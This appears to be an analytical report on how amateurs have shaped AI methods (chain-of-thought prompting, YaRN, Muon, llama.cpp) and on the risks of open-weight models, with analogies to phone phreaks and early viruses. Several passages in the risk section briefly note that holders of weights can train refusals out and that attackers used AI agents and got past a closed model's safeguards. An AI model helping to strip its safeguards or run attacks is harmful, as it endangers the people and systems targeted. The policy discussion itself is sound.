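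Datasets spread furthest. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published Infinity Instruct, a set of examples it had made to refine its own models. Within three months, outside developers had used it to train more than 130 other models, which improved those models without anyone needing to merge them. The academy's interviewee was pleased that many of those developers published their models in turn.

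Developers also share evaluation tools. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness runs the same tests on different models so that developers can compare results fairly, and they can also add new tests to it. The Beijing academy relies on other people's tests because it can't write enough of its own.

Software for training models accumulates contributions too, but fewer people can make them. The National Library of Norway worked with Hugging Face to convert training code from one programming framework to another. The library kept the parts specific to its own data, and the rest was useful to both. But EleutherAI seldom receives outside contributions to its training program, GPT-NeoX, because the work requires so much expertise.

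Tools, formats, datasets and tests have two advantages over weights. People can check and improve each of them separately, and they last longer. Earlier research cited by Linåker and colleagues found that Hugging Face users gather around a new model and soon move on to the next one. A fine-tuned variant then loses most of its users, but a good test or file format still works with the new model.

The interviewees reported much less cooperation on the weights. Even SpeakLeash, a Polish non-profit that gathers data with the help of volunteers, leaves the training mostly to its own team because few people in Poland have the skills. Hugging Face used start-ups' comments on an unfinished version of its SmolLM model before release, but only invited start-ups could take part.

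Outsiders can still influence a later model if its developer learns from what they find. Two researchers studied *glitch tokens*, pieces of text that make a model fail in strange but repeatable ways, and traced some of the failures to tokens that had rarely appeared in a model's training data. This was much easier to confirm for models with public training data, such as those of the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers contributed no weights or code, but a developer at the institute said their finding had led to work that improved its models.

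Volunteers can also work on a single model if they organise before training starts. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries joined the BigScience project, which trained the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Later projects reused its methods and some of what its members had learned, but had to train new weights.

A newer project, Marin, is trying to develop models the way programmers develop open-source software. Contributors propose changes to the training process through pull requests, and other people review them. Anyone can read and dispute a proposed improvement before training begins, though somebody still has to pay for the run.

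## What amateurs have invented in AI so far

Companies rarely build outsiders' weights into their next models, but they can adopt outsiders' methods more easily. Anyone who reads about a better way to prompt or train one model can try it on another. If amateurs have changed the leading models, they have most likely done it by inventing methods.

### Asking a model to show its working

In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote fluent English but got most multiplication problems wrong. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, could use a version of GPT-3 called Dragon. In July some players found that Dragon did arithmetic much better if a character in the story explained each step, according to *NN Inner Monologue* (Gwern, 2021). Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, also keeps an *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* that lists early examples. Players on the forum 4chan had the model do arithmetic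 as Holo, a wolf spirit from a series of Japanese novels, and as Lilly, a character in a romance game.

The technique works because a language model writes one token at a time and can use what it has already written as notes. A model that has to give 47 × 36 in one go mostly guesses. If it first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, it only has to add the two numbers. Smaller steps are also easier to get right, which matters because errors compound. A model that gets each of five steps right 90 per cent of the time solves the whole problem 59 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, it solves the problem 95 per cent of the time. Gwern guesses that a developer might need a model more than ten times as large to gain as much without the technique.

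Zachary Robertson tried something similar inside AI Dungeon. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* (2020), he split adding up a list into two repeated questions. One copy of GPT-3 picked out the first number, and another kept a running total. He thought anyone with patience and an hour to spare could repeat it.

In January 2022, Google researchers Wei, Wang and colleagues published their version in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight questions with worked answers before each new question. On a set of school maths problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tested. Models far below 100 billion weights gained nothing, and sometimes did worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

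Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out the reasoning worked. Having the model write a row of dots instead of reasoning gave it extra computation but didn't improve its answers. Putting the explanation after the answer didn't help either. The model needed to write meaningful steps before it answered.

The players seem to have been the first to find that a large enough model would write out its working on request, with no further training. Others had already trained a model to do it. Wei and colleagues credit Wang Ling and colleagues, who trained one from scratch in 2017, and Karl Cobbe and colleagues, who fine-tuned one in 2021. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) adds Maxwell Nye and colleagues, who had models write intermediate results on "scratchpads".

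Nothing suggests that the Google team learned the technique from the players. Denny Zhou, a team member, recalled showing his child's homework to people who asked him how to write such a prompt (Zhou, October 2022). Gwern counts several separate rediscoveries, so researchers would probably have found the technique within a year or two without the players. By 2023 developers were routinely training models on step-by-step text, and the reasoning models that followed depend on it.

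The players chose the problem, while OpenAI had paid for the model and kept its weights private. The best-known amateur discovery in AI therefore supports letting the public use strong models, but it provides little evidence about whether people need the weights.

### Stretching a model's memory

Three years later, hobbyists trying to make a model handle longer texts made a discovery that did require the weights, since they had to change the calculations inside the model.

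A language model needs information about the order of its tokens. Many models use *rotary position encoding*, which Jianlin Su, then at the Chinese company Zhuiyi, described on his blog in 2021. The model pairs up some of the numbers that represent each token and treats each pair like the hand of a clock. It turns the hand by a fixed angle for every position in the text, so the angle between two tokens' hands depends on how far apart the tokens are. Some hands turn much faster than others.

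Meta trained its first Llama models on stretches of up to 2,048 tokens. If a hand turns 0.1 degrees per position, the angles in training went up to about 205 degrees. In a text of 8,192 tokens the angle reaches 819 degrees, which is outside that range, and the model's output becomes incoherent.

In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev, who was fine-tuning a Llama model for interactive fiction, divided every token's position by four. Token 8,000 was then treated as token 2,000, which brought all the angles back within the range used in training. The change took a few lines of code, plus some fine-tuning to adapt the model to fractional positions.

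Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta published the same idea on 27 June, days after kaiokendev. They extended the context window of Llama models to 32,768 tokens with a short round of fine-tuning. They acknowledged kaiokendev's blog post, but had heard about it just before their own release and would have published anyway.

The next improvement came from Bowen Peng, who posted on Reddit's r/LocalLLaMA as bloc97. Dividing every position by four also slows the fast hands, which help the model tell neighbouring words apart. A hand that turned 57 degrees between one word and the next now turns only 14. Peng suggested slowing the fast hands much less than the slow ones. That August, he published a refined method called YaRN with Jeffrey Quesnelle, another contributor to the forum, and two others. YaRN leaves the fastest hands alone, slows the slowest ones fully and slows those in between by intermediate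 amounts.

DeepSeek used YaRN to extend the context window of its V3 model to 128,000 tokens. Forum members had developed the method for their own reasons and at little cost, using a model that Meta had paid to pre-train. DeepSeek then paid to apply it to a much larger model.

### Muon: a contest to train a small model

Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in late 2024, is the best evidence that outsiders can affect how companies train their largest models. *Optimizing LLM Pre-Training* describes Jordan as an independent researcher at the time. He had six co-authors, including Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse of MIT, so the group included both amateurs and academics.

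Muon came out of a speed contest that Jordan based on Andrej Karpathy's program for reproducing GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In May 2024, Karpathy's program took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Entrants also use eight H100s, and they train a model of 124 million weights until it reaches a set score at predicting text. The score corresponds to typically giving the correct next token a probability of about one in 27. Each record comes with its code and a log so that others can repeat it and build on it. At $3 an hour per chip, the 45-minute run costs $18 and a three-minute run costs $1.20.

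#### What Muon does to an update

During training, a program repeatedly tests the model on a batch of text and calculates a *gradient*, a number for each weight that indicates which way to move it to reduce the errors. An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. For years most developers used AdamW, which divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's usual size, so that every weight moves by a similar amount.

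AdamW treats weights one at a time. Muon treats a whole grid of weights together, in three steps:

1. It adds the new gradient, Gₜ, to a running total called momentum: Mₜ = 0.95 Mₜ₋₁ + Gₜ
2. It *orthogonalises* the result, which means making the change about equally strong in every direction: Oₜ ≈ UVᵀ, where Mₜ = UΣVᵀ
3. It moves the weights by that amount: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η Oₜ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. U and V describe the directions in which the grid acts, and Σ holds the strength of each direction, called its *singular value*.

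Take a grid of four weights, with two inputs and two outputs, whose momentum is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Output 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If both inputs go up by one, each output changes by 1.8. If one input goes up by one and the other goes down by one, the outputs change by only 0.2, in opposite directions. The proposed change therefore has a strong direction, of strength 1.8, and a weak one, of strength 0.2.

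If the gradients had been steady, AdamW would turn all four numbers into roughly 1. The strong direction would then have a strength of 2 and the weak one none, so the model would learn nothing about how the two inputs differ. Muon would turn the grid into 1, 0, 0, 1, which has a strength of 1 in both directions. Jordan attributes Muon's success to the fact that a few directions usually dominate updates in large models, and Muon amplifies rare ones that also matter for learning.

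Calculating U and V exactly would be slow. Muon uses a *Newton–Schulz iteration* instead, which needs only matrix multiplication, the operation that AI chips do fastest. It scales the grid down and then applies the same formula five times. Each round changes a strength s to

3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

For the grid above, the strengths change as follows:

| Direction | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
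|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Weak | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.13 | 0.75 |

The strong direction starts nine times as strong as the weak one, and they end up almost equal. Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* gives the usual range of final strengths as 0.7 to 1.3, which is close enough to 1 in practice.

Muon works only on the weight matrices in a model's hidden layers. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) recommend keeping AdamW for the rest, including the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back.

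#### How much faster it is

Jordan and colleagues report that Muon improved the speed record in the GPT-2 contest by a factor of 1.35. It also cut the record for a small image-recognition task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one chip. They used $175 of computing to train a model that performed as well as the largest GPT-2.

People often announce faster optimisers that turn out not to be faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) found that many researchers had compared new methods with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely used set-up for a model of 100 million weights, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a new method could appear twice as fast as AdamW without beating a tuned version.

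A contest helps with this problem because the holder of the old record has good reason to tune it well. But a contest doesn't show whether the gain lasts in larger models. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the advantage of the new optimisers shrank as models grew. *Muon: A Scalable Matrix Orthogonalization Optimizer*, a set of reading notes, gives a gain of about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, an earlier report from the open training project Marin, measured a gain of 30 to 40 per cent per training step for Muon and similar methods over a well-tuned AdamW. It also includes a warning that an optimiser that is faster early in a run can be slower by the end.

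#### The scaling study

In February 2025 Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, the company that later made Kimi K3, published a study of Muon at larger scale. They found that it needed *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and a correction to the size of each update based on the dimensions of the grid, so that one learning rate suited the whole model. With these changes, Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW to reach the same result. They then used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights.

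The three estimates differ a great deal, but even the lowest one is worth a lot of money to a large developer. Suppose that a company would have spent $170 million on training, the estimated cost of Llama 3.1:

| Speed gain | Source | Computing still needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Tests at 1.2 billion weights | 91% | $15 million |
| 1.35 times | The GPT-2 contest | 74% | $44 million |
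| 2 times | Moonshot's study | 50% | $85 million |

Part of the gap between 1.1 and 2 probably comes from differences in how carefully each team tuned AdamW, the problem Wen and colleagues describe. But Moonshot then risked its own money training Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model released in July 2025, with Muon. At that size, some of the model's internal scores could grow until training failed, so Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the weights responsible whenever the scores pass a limit. Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and NVIDIA names GLM-5 and Kimi K2 among the best open models trained with it.

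Muon also suits the way large companies train models. They spread each batch of text over thousands of chips, and past a certain size, the model learns less per token from larger batches. Essential AI, a company run by Ashish Vaswani, found in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) that this loss is much smaller with Muon than with AdamW, so a developer can use more chips at once and finish sooner.

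Treating weights as a grid was not new. Google researchers had published Shampoo, an optimiser that does so, in 2018, and the Newton–Schulz method is much older. Jordan's group chose the problem, found a version that needed little compute, and showed publicly that it worked. Each experiment cost them a few dollars. Moonshot paid to find out whether the method still worked at a scale the group could not have afforded to test.

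### More people with a model of their own

Other amateur projects did little to improve the best models but gave many more people a model they could use and alter.

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 because OpenAI would not release it. They assembled the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. Google lent them chips for GPT-J, a model of 6 billion weights that came out in June 2021. In 2022, the cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing for GPT-NeoX-20B, which had a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. According to Lee and colleagues, EleutherAI was the first group to call a language model "open source", and it released GPT-NeoX-20B with its code and data.

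EleutherAI was copying a company's invention, but it also helped to spread a better one, Su's rotary position encoding. Its members tested the method, explained it in English in April 2021 and built it into GPT-J, and Meta later used it in Llama. EleutherAI's work also benefited some AI Dungeon players. After the game's owners began filtering stories in 2021, many players moved to NovelAI, a rival that started with EleutherAI's models, or to KoboldAI, a program they could run themselves. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, still lists EleutherAI's later Pythia models among the few that are fully open.

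Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, did the same for pictures. It learns to remove random noise from images, so it can start from pure noise and clean it up in stages until the picture matches a written description. It fits on a gaming graphics card because it works on a compressed version of the picture with 48 times fewer numbers. Academics in Munich designed it with the company Runway, and Stability AI paid for the computing. The training images came from LAION, a volunteer group that Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg, helped found.

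In December 2022 the programmer Simo Ryu adapted LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs little computing power, to Stable Diffusion. People could then share a new style or character as a file of a few megabytes instead of a complete model. Two months later Lvmin Zhang, a doctoral student at Stanford, published ControlNet. It copies part of the model and trains the copy to follow a sketch or a pose while the original stays unchanged. Hobbyists also rebuilt DreamBooth, Google's method for teaching a model to draw a particular person or object from a few photographs, because Google had described it without releasing the code.

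Ré (2023), a Stanford computer scientist, saw the work of EleutherAI, LAION and the makers of Stable Diffusion as the start of a movement like the one around Linux. In *AI's Linux Moment*, Ré argued that more people can contribute to AI than to an operating system because many improvements come from better data, and preparing data takes less specialised skill than kernel programming. LAION's work supports this. But Ré noted that Stability had donated a huge amount of computing, and volunteers could not count on such donations continuing.

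In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama models to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within days. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, published llama.cpp, a plain C++ program that ran the smallest of them on a MacBook. Most AI software at the time assumed an Nvidia card and a long list of other programs. Gerganov quantised the weights to 4 bits, as academics had already done with other models, which brought the smallest Llama down to about 3.5 gigabytes. His contribution was a program that ordinary people could install, and popular applications for running models at home, such as Ollama and LM Studio, were built around it.

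OpenClaw is the recent case that looks most like the Apple I. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had already made his money from a software company, built the first version in November 2025 for his own use. It is a harness that runs on the user's computer and connects a model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It keeps its memory in text files and checks at intervals for anything to do. The large AI companies had all the parts but had not sold a personal assistant that worked this way. OpenClaw went viral in January 2026 and within weeks had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. Its users can choose an open model, but it also works with closed ones, and Steinberger did not need access to any model's weights to write it.

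### What companies invented

Much hobby fine-tuning depends on LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in June 2021. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-3 produced a new 350-gigabyte copy of the model for every task. LoRA reduced the part that changed to about 35 megabytes, so a company could store thousands of versions. The invention passed from a large company to hobbyists, the reverse of the story about open source pioneers.

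Google supplied an even more important invention. In 2017 eight of its researchers (Vaswani et al.) published the *transformer*, the design behind almost all current language models. Older translation systems read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with each other at once, which makes it better at connecting distant words and much faster to train on many chips.

The largest model in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, trained for three and a half days on eight chips, or 672 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that would be about $2,000, less than an Altair cost in today's money. The team must have spent far more on failed attempts and salaries. But amateurs could have afforded the final run, so the price of computing doesn't explain why they didn't invent the transformer. Google employed eight people who could work on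 the problem full-time, share an office with other experts and try many ideas that failed.

Universities fall somewhere between companies and hobbyists. Ré cites his student Tri Dao, whose 2022 method for running transformers faster became standard in the industry. Graduate students often choose their own problems, like hobbyists, but they have a stipend and access to a laboratory's chips.

### Where the makers went

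Meyer's tinkerers leave their network when a technology begins to look profitable. Many of the people behind these inventions have left in some sense:

| Maker | Work | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Zachary Robertson | Splitting tasks into steps for GPT-3 | Doctoral study at Stanford |
| Connor Leahy and Leo Gao | EleutherAI | Leahy co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, and Gao joined OpenAI |
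| Jianlin Su | Rotary position encoding | A job at Moonshot AI |
| Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle | YaRN | Nous Research, a company that Quesnelle co-founded |
| Keller Jordan | Muon | A job at OpenAI from December 2024 |
| Georgi Gerganov | llama.cpp | His own company, ggml.ai, which joined Hugging Face in 2026 |
| Peter Steinberger | OpenClaw | A job at OpenAI from February 2026 |

Kaiokendev has stayed pseudonymous. According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, which summarises an article in *The Atlantic*, Robertson's post did not lead to a career in the industry, and he seems to remember little about the discovery.

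The table fits Meyer's account only in part. His tinkerers start an industry, but here the industry already existed and hired them, much as companies hired volunteers who had shown they could work on Linux. Taking a job is also less risky than starting a company, so people may leave earlier than Meyer's model predicts. Jordan joined OpenAI within months of inventing Muon, before Moonshot had shown that it worked at scale.

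Leaving hasn't always ended the sharing. Gerganov's program is still open, Su's employer published its Muon study, and OpenAI agreed to support OpenClaw as an independent open source project. The GPT-2 contest could continue without Jordan because its rules were fixed and its code was public. The record stood at about three minutes in January 2025, and later that year other entrants cut it to two minutes and 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The public loses whatever these people now invent privately for their employers, and nobody outside can measure that loss.

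### Do small innovations on small models matter?

Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, thinks people outside the large companies can no longer influence AI. In *The World Is Something We Make* (October 2026), he writes that they cannot take back control "because small innovations on small models have no relevance or impact".

Ideas that start on small models can work on much larger ones. Muon began as a small innovation on a model with 124 million weights, and within a year Moonshot had used it on one about 8,000 times larger. YaRN also began on small models, and the original transformer was a modest experiment by current standards.

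Recht's argument about control is stronger. Jordan's group could not have shown that Muon works in a model with a trillion weights, and Muon had an effect only because Moonshot chose to test and adopt it. Outsiders can propose methods, but a few companies decide which ones reach the leading models. Many proposals also fail at larger scale. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* warns that not all of the contest's improvements will carry over to larger models, and the shrinking gains in Wen and colleagues' tests suggest the same. Muon is one success among dozens of tricks that entrants have tried.

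The record of which amateur methods companies have adopted is also incomplete. Outsiders know that Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek use Muon and YaRN because these companies publish reports on how they train their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less, so amateur methods may have influenced closed models more than anyone can document, or hardly at all.

Recht's remedy is a fully open model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. He predicts that programmers would learn to train it 1,000 times more efficiently within months. He bases this on the history of machine learning, in which shared tasks, data and code have repeatedly led to rapid progress, from digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s to protein structure prediction. Entrants in the GPT-2 contest also made rapid progress this way, but far less than he predicts. They made training about 19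 times faster in roughly a year and a half, and some of that gain is specific to a small model and a low target. A contest on a large model would also cost far more per attempt than $1.20, so fewer people could enter.

Kelkar, a colleague of Recht's, reads the essay as a call for a research community that doesn't depend on the business models of the large laboratories. On that reading, the question is whether researchers can work on what they choose. Muon's success doesn't settle that question, because most of the method's later development happened inside companies.

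Some small models are worth improving even if no company copies the result. In *small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel wants a model that he would maintain himself and that imitates his writing and knows his tastes. Such a "Colin model" would matter only to him and the people who work with him. Most of what hobbyists have made with llama.cpp and Stable Diffusion also matters to only a few people. These programs have changed who can use AI far more than they have changed what the best models can do, and Recht's sentence leaves them out because it is only about influence over the large companies.

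## What open release puts at risk, then and now

Supporters of open models argue from the history of early hobby computing, when sharing did little damage. An Altair with 256 bytes of memory and no connection to other machines could not harm anything outside the room. The clearest loser was Microsoft, whose BASIC the hobbyists copied. Today's models can help people break into computer systems, so these supporters have to assume that openness will do no more harm now than it did then.

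### Free telephone calls

In the 1970s, a clever amateur could attack the telephone network. AT&T's equipment controlled long-distance calls with audible tones, which travelled on the same line as the callers' voices, so anyone who could make the tones could control the equipment. People did this with a *blue box*, a small device with thirteen buttons. Kleinfield explains how it worked in *Captain Crunch’s secrets, or beating the phone system*, a 1978 newspaper report. The user dialled a free number and then sounded a tone of 2,600 cycles per second, which seized a long-distance line. The buttons could then send the call anywhere in the world, while the billing machinery recorded only the free call.

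Enthusiasts who explored the network this way called themselves *phone phreaks*. John Draper, the best known, took the name Captain Crunch from a cereal whose free toy whistle produced the right tone. Salon's *From “phreaks” to Apple* (2013) describes how a magazine article about phreaks turned Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak into entrepreneurs. They built and sold blue boxes before founding Apple.

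AT&T estimated that it lost about $27 million to long-distance fraud of all kinds in 1977, or 0.15 per cent of its $18 billion long-distance revenue. Much of the fraud needed no electronics, since people could give a false credit card number or charge a call to a stranger. Gum and Oxford's *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article in the telephone company's own magazine, put provable losses from electronic devices at about $1 million a year, though the real total may have been many times higher.

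Phreaks invented the blue box but were not its main users. AT&T questioned 653 blue box users over several years. Nearly half were businessmen, and the next largest group was criminals, who liked that the box left no record of their calls. One student made blue boxes and sold them for $300 each to customers who did not need to know how the telephone network worked.

Some phreaks helped AT&T. Joe Engressia, who was blind and could whistle the tone with perfect pitch, called its staff to report faults he had found, and one of its subsidiaries hired him in 1977. Another phreak told Gum and Oxford's magazine that he called late at night to avoid tying up a line. When the interviewer asked what would happen if everyone did it, he admitted there would be a problem.

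AT&T could not take back the design of the blue box, which had spread through magazines and a phreaks' newsletter, but it owned the network. It installed equipment that detected the box's tones, and it planned to have the control signals for much of the country on a separate path that callers could not reach by 1981.

### The first viruses

Early viruses on home computers spread by floppy disk and were mostly a nuisance. In 1982 Rich Skrenta, a 15-year-old, wrote Elk Cloner for the Apple II. It displayed a short poem every fiftieth time someone started the computer from an infected disk.

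The damage grew once computers were connected. The Internet grew from about 200 computers in 1982 to more than 60,000 by early 1989, according to a report by the auditors of the US Congress (GAO, 1989). On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one machine to the next. Within hours it had reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers, about one in ten, and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. The program got in through two flaws in common system software and through weak passwords.

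University experts cleared the 1988 Morris worm from most sites in two days. People lost computing time and work, but the worm apparently did no permanent damage. GAO warned, though, that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage or exposed private information.

Later dangers from open software, such as Heartbleed and the xz backdoor, came from a flaw or malicious code hidden in a program that people trusted. The greater worry about an open model is that it might do exactly what an attacker wants.

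### What changes when the weights are public

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. Moonshot could not switch off Kimi K3 for everyone, because people have already downloaded the weights.

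Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies that host models can watch for misuse. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals out and run the model without a hosting company monitoring its use.

A capable open model also gives its user skills they never had to learn, including a programmer's. Altair owners could do only what they could program, which limited the damage that careless or malicious owners could do.

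Nobody could recall the blue box, just as nobody can recall an open model, and customers bought it ready-made. But AT&T could repair the network it owned, and in the meantime it lost only money. The danger from an open model therefore depends a good deal on whether someone can repair whatever an attacker uses it against, and how quickly.

### Amodei's position

After Anthropic declined to sign the technology industry's letter in defence of open weights, Dario Amodei wrote on the company's website on 27 July 2026 that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

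Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may carry a higher risk here, since their developers can't easily impose safeguards, monitor use or withdraw a release. But stopping American businesses from using open models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

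He proposes three measures instead:

- Governments should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
- They should act against industrial-scale distillation.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter but rejects its suggestion that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years at best. A software company can send a correction to millions of computers, but a government facing a new virus has to develop, manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Amodei offers no evidence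 that any current open model could help this much, and an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work. He says testing should settle the question.

An example with invented numbers shows why he wants the tests done before release. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 1 unit a year for five years, with a 5 per cent chance that it also lets attackers do 30 units of extra damage a year. A company that keeps the weights can withdraw the model after one bad year, but if it publishes them, the damage continues for all five.

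| How the company releases the model | Expected benefit | Expected damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, and withdrawn after a bad year | 4.8 | 1.5 | +3.3 |
| Open, without a test | 5.0 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Open, after a test that catches four in five dangerous models | 4.8 | 1.5 | +3.3 |
| Open, without a test, but with only a 0.1 per cent chance of danger | 5.0 | 0.15 | +4.85 |

The last row supports exempting weak models. The table leaves out the value of the extra things people can do with open models, and its results depend heavily on the 30 units. If attackers could do nearly as much damage with other tools, the extra damage would be small and releasing the model untested would be worth it.

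Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei wrote that a ban would shield American companies from competition, and that this had never been his goal. But even a test that applied to everyone could favour closed models, because a company that runs its own model can add filters and monitoring to pass, while an open model has to be safe without them. Amodei thinks researchers may find ways to make open models safer, and mentions joint work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

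Such tests would also have to cover Chinese developers, who make most of the popular open models. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it has as much reason as anyone to prevent biological weapons. Until it does, American testing would apply mainly to American models.

### The case that openness protects people

The signatories of the July letter reply that closed models aren't safe either, since they can fail without outsiders noticing. They also argue that if a few companies hold all the powerful models, each company becomes a single point of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests in advance. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a product can be withdrawn, but it is a weak safeguard for open models because they can't be withdrawn once released.

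Attackers have used closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a cyber espionage campaign in which the attackers had an AI agent carry out the stages of the operation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. Published cases therefore tend to overstate the closed models' share of misuse. The November campaign supports both sides of the debate over open release, since the attackers got past a closed model's safeguards but the company could find and stop them.

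The letter's other claim is that open models help defenders simulate attacks and find weaknesses before attackers do. An open model is especially useful to a hospital or a bank that can't send confidential code to another company. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on computer security, doubts that the two sides can benefit equally. The summary of its *One does not simply defend agentically* states that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, although they can do much with it. One likely reason is that a defender's agent might shut down the system it is supposed to protect, while an attacker whose agent fails can try again.

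Lambert and Xu rely on the old argument that many eyes catch more flaws. Researchers can learn a lot from an open model, and their findings may improve the next one. But nobody can correct the copies that people have already downloaded, and an attacker would not want to install the safer version. Outside scrutiny therefore helps a model's honest users much more than it helps the victims of its misuse.

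Members of r/LocalLLaMA make the simpler argument that bad actors would exist without open models. This is a fair reason to count only the harm that open models add, but a less convincing reason to think they add none. Draper would have explored the telephone network even if nobody had sold blue boxes, but the businessmen who bought them would probably have paid for their calls.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

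On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (summarised in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that let a model carry out an attack step by step. Security staff originally used them to test their own organisations' defences. The NCSC said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to other companies' models.

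The frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. But the NCSC found that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. For now, the attacks are also easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

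This is good evidence that criminals use open models and that low prices matter to them. It is much weaker evidence of how many attacks open models have added, because the NCSC mentions open models and illegal resellers together and gives no figure for either. Suppose attackers carried out 600 attacks with open models. Open weights added 100 attacks if 500 of the 600 would have gone ahead with resold access to a closed model, but they added 500 if only 100 would have gone ahead.

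The timing is also inconclusive. Kimi K3's weights came out in late July, shortly before the rise, but earlier open models could already help attackers. In an independent evaluation cited in Lawfare, Kimi 2.5, which Moonshot released in January, was competitive with the leading closed models on structured security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers may have lacked the frameworks until then.

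*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was helping to uncover. The NCSC's David Chismon nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature.

So far, open models seem to have made ordinary attacks easier and more frequent, in a field where victims can usually protect themselves. The evidence doesn't cover biological attacks, which victims often can't protect themselves against.

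### The radio amateurs and the Act of 1912

The US government has restricted a technical hobby before. In the early twentieth century thousands of Americans built radio transmitters at home, and they needed no licence until late 1912. Their transmissions interfered with signals from ships, commercial stations and the navy. A bill to regulate radio reached Congress in December 1911, and President Taft signed it on 13 August 1912, four months after the *Titanic* sank.

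The U.S. Congress (1912) set limits on hobbyist radio. A private station that neither did commercial business nor developed equipment for sale could not transmit on a wavelength above 200 metres or use more than one kilowatt of power, or half a kilowatt within five nautical miles of a naval or military station. Anyone who transmitted across state lines without a licence risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of their equipment. A false distress call could bring five years in prison. Officials could grant special licences for experiments at any wavelength and power, and every licence allowed the president to close the station in wartime.

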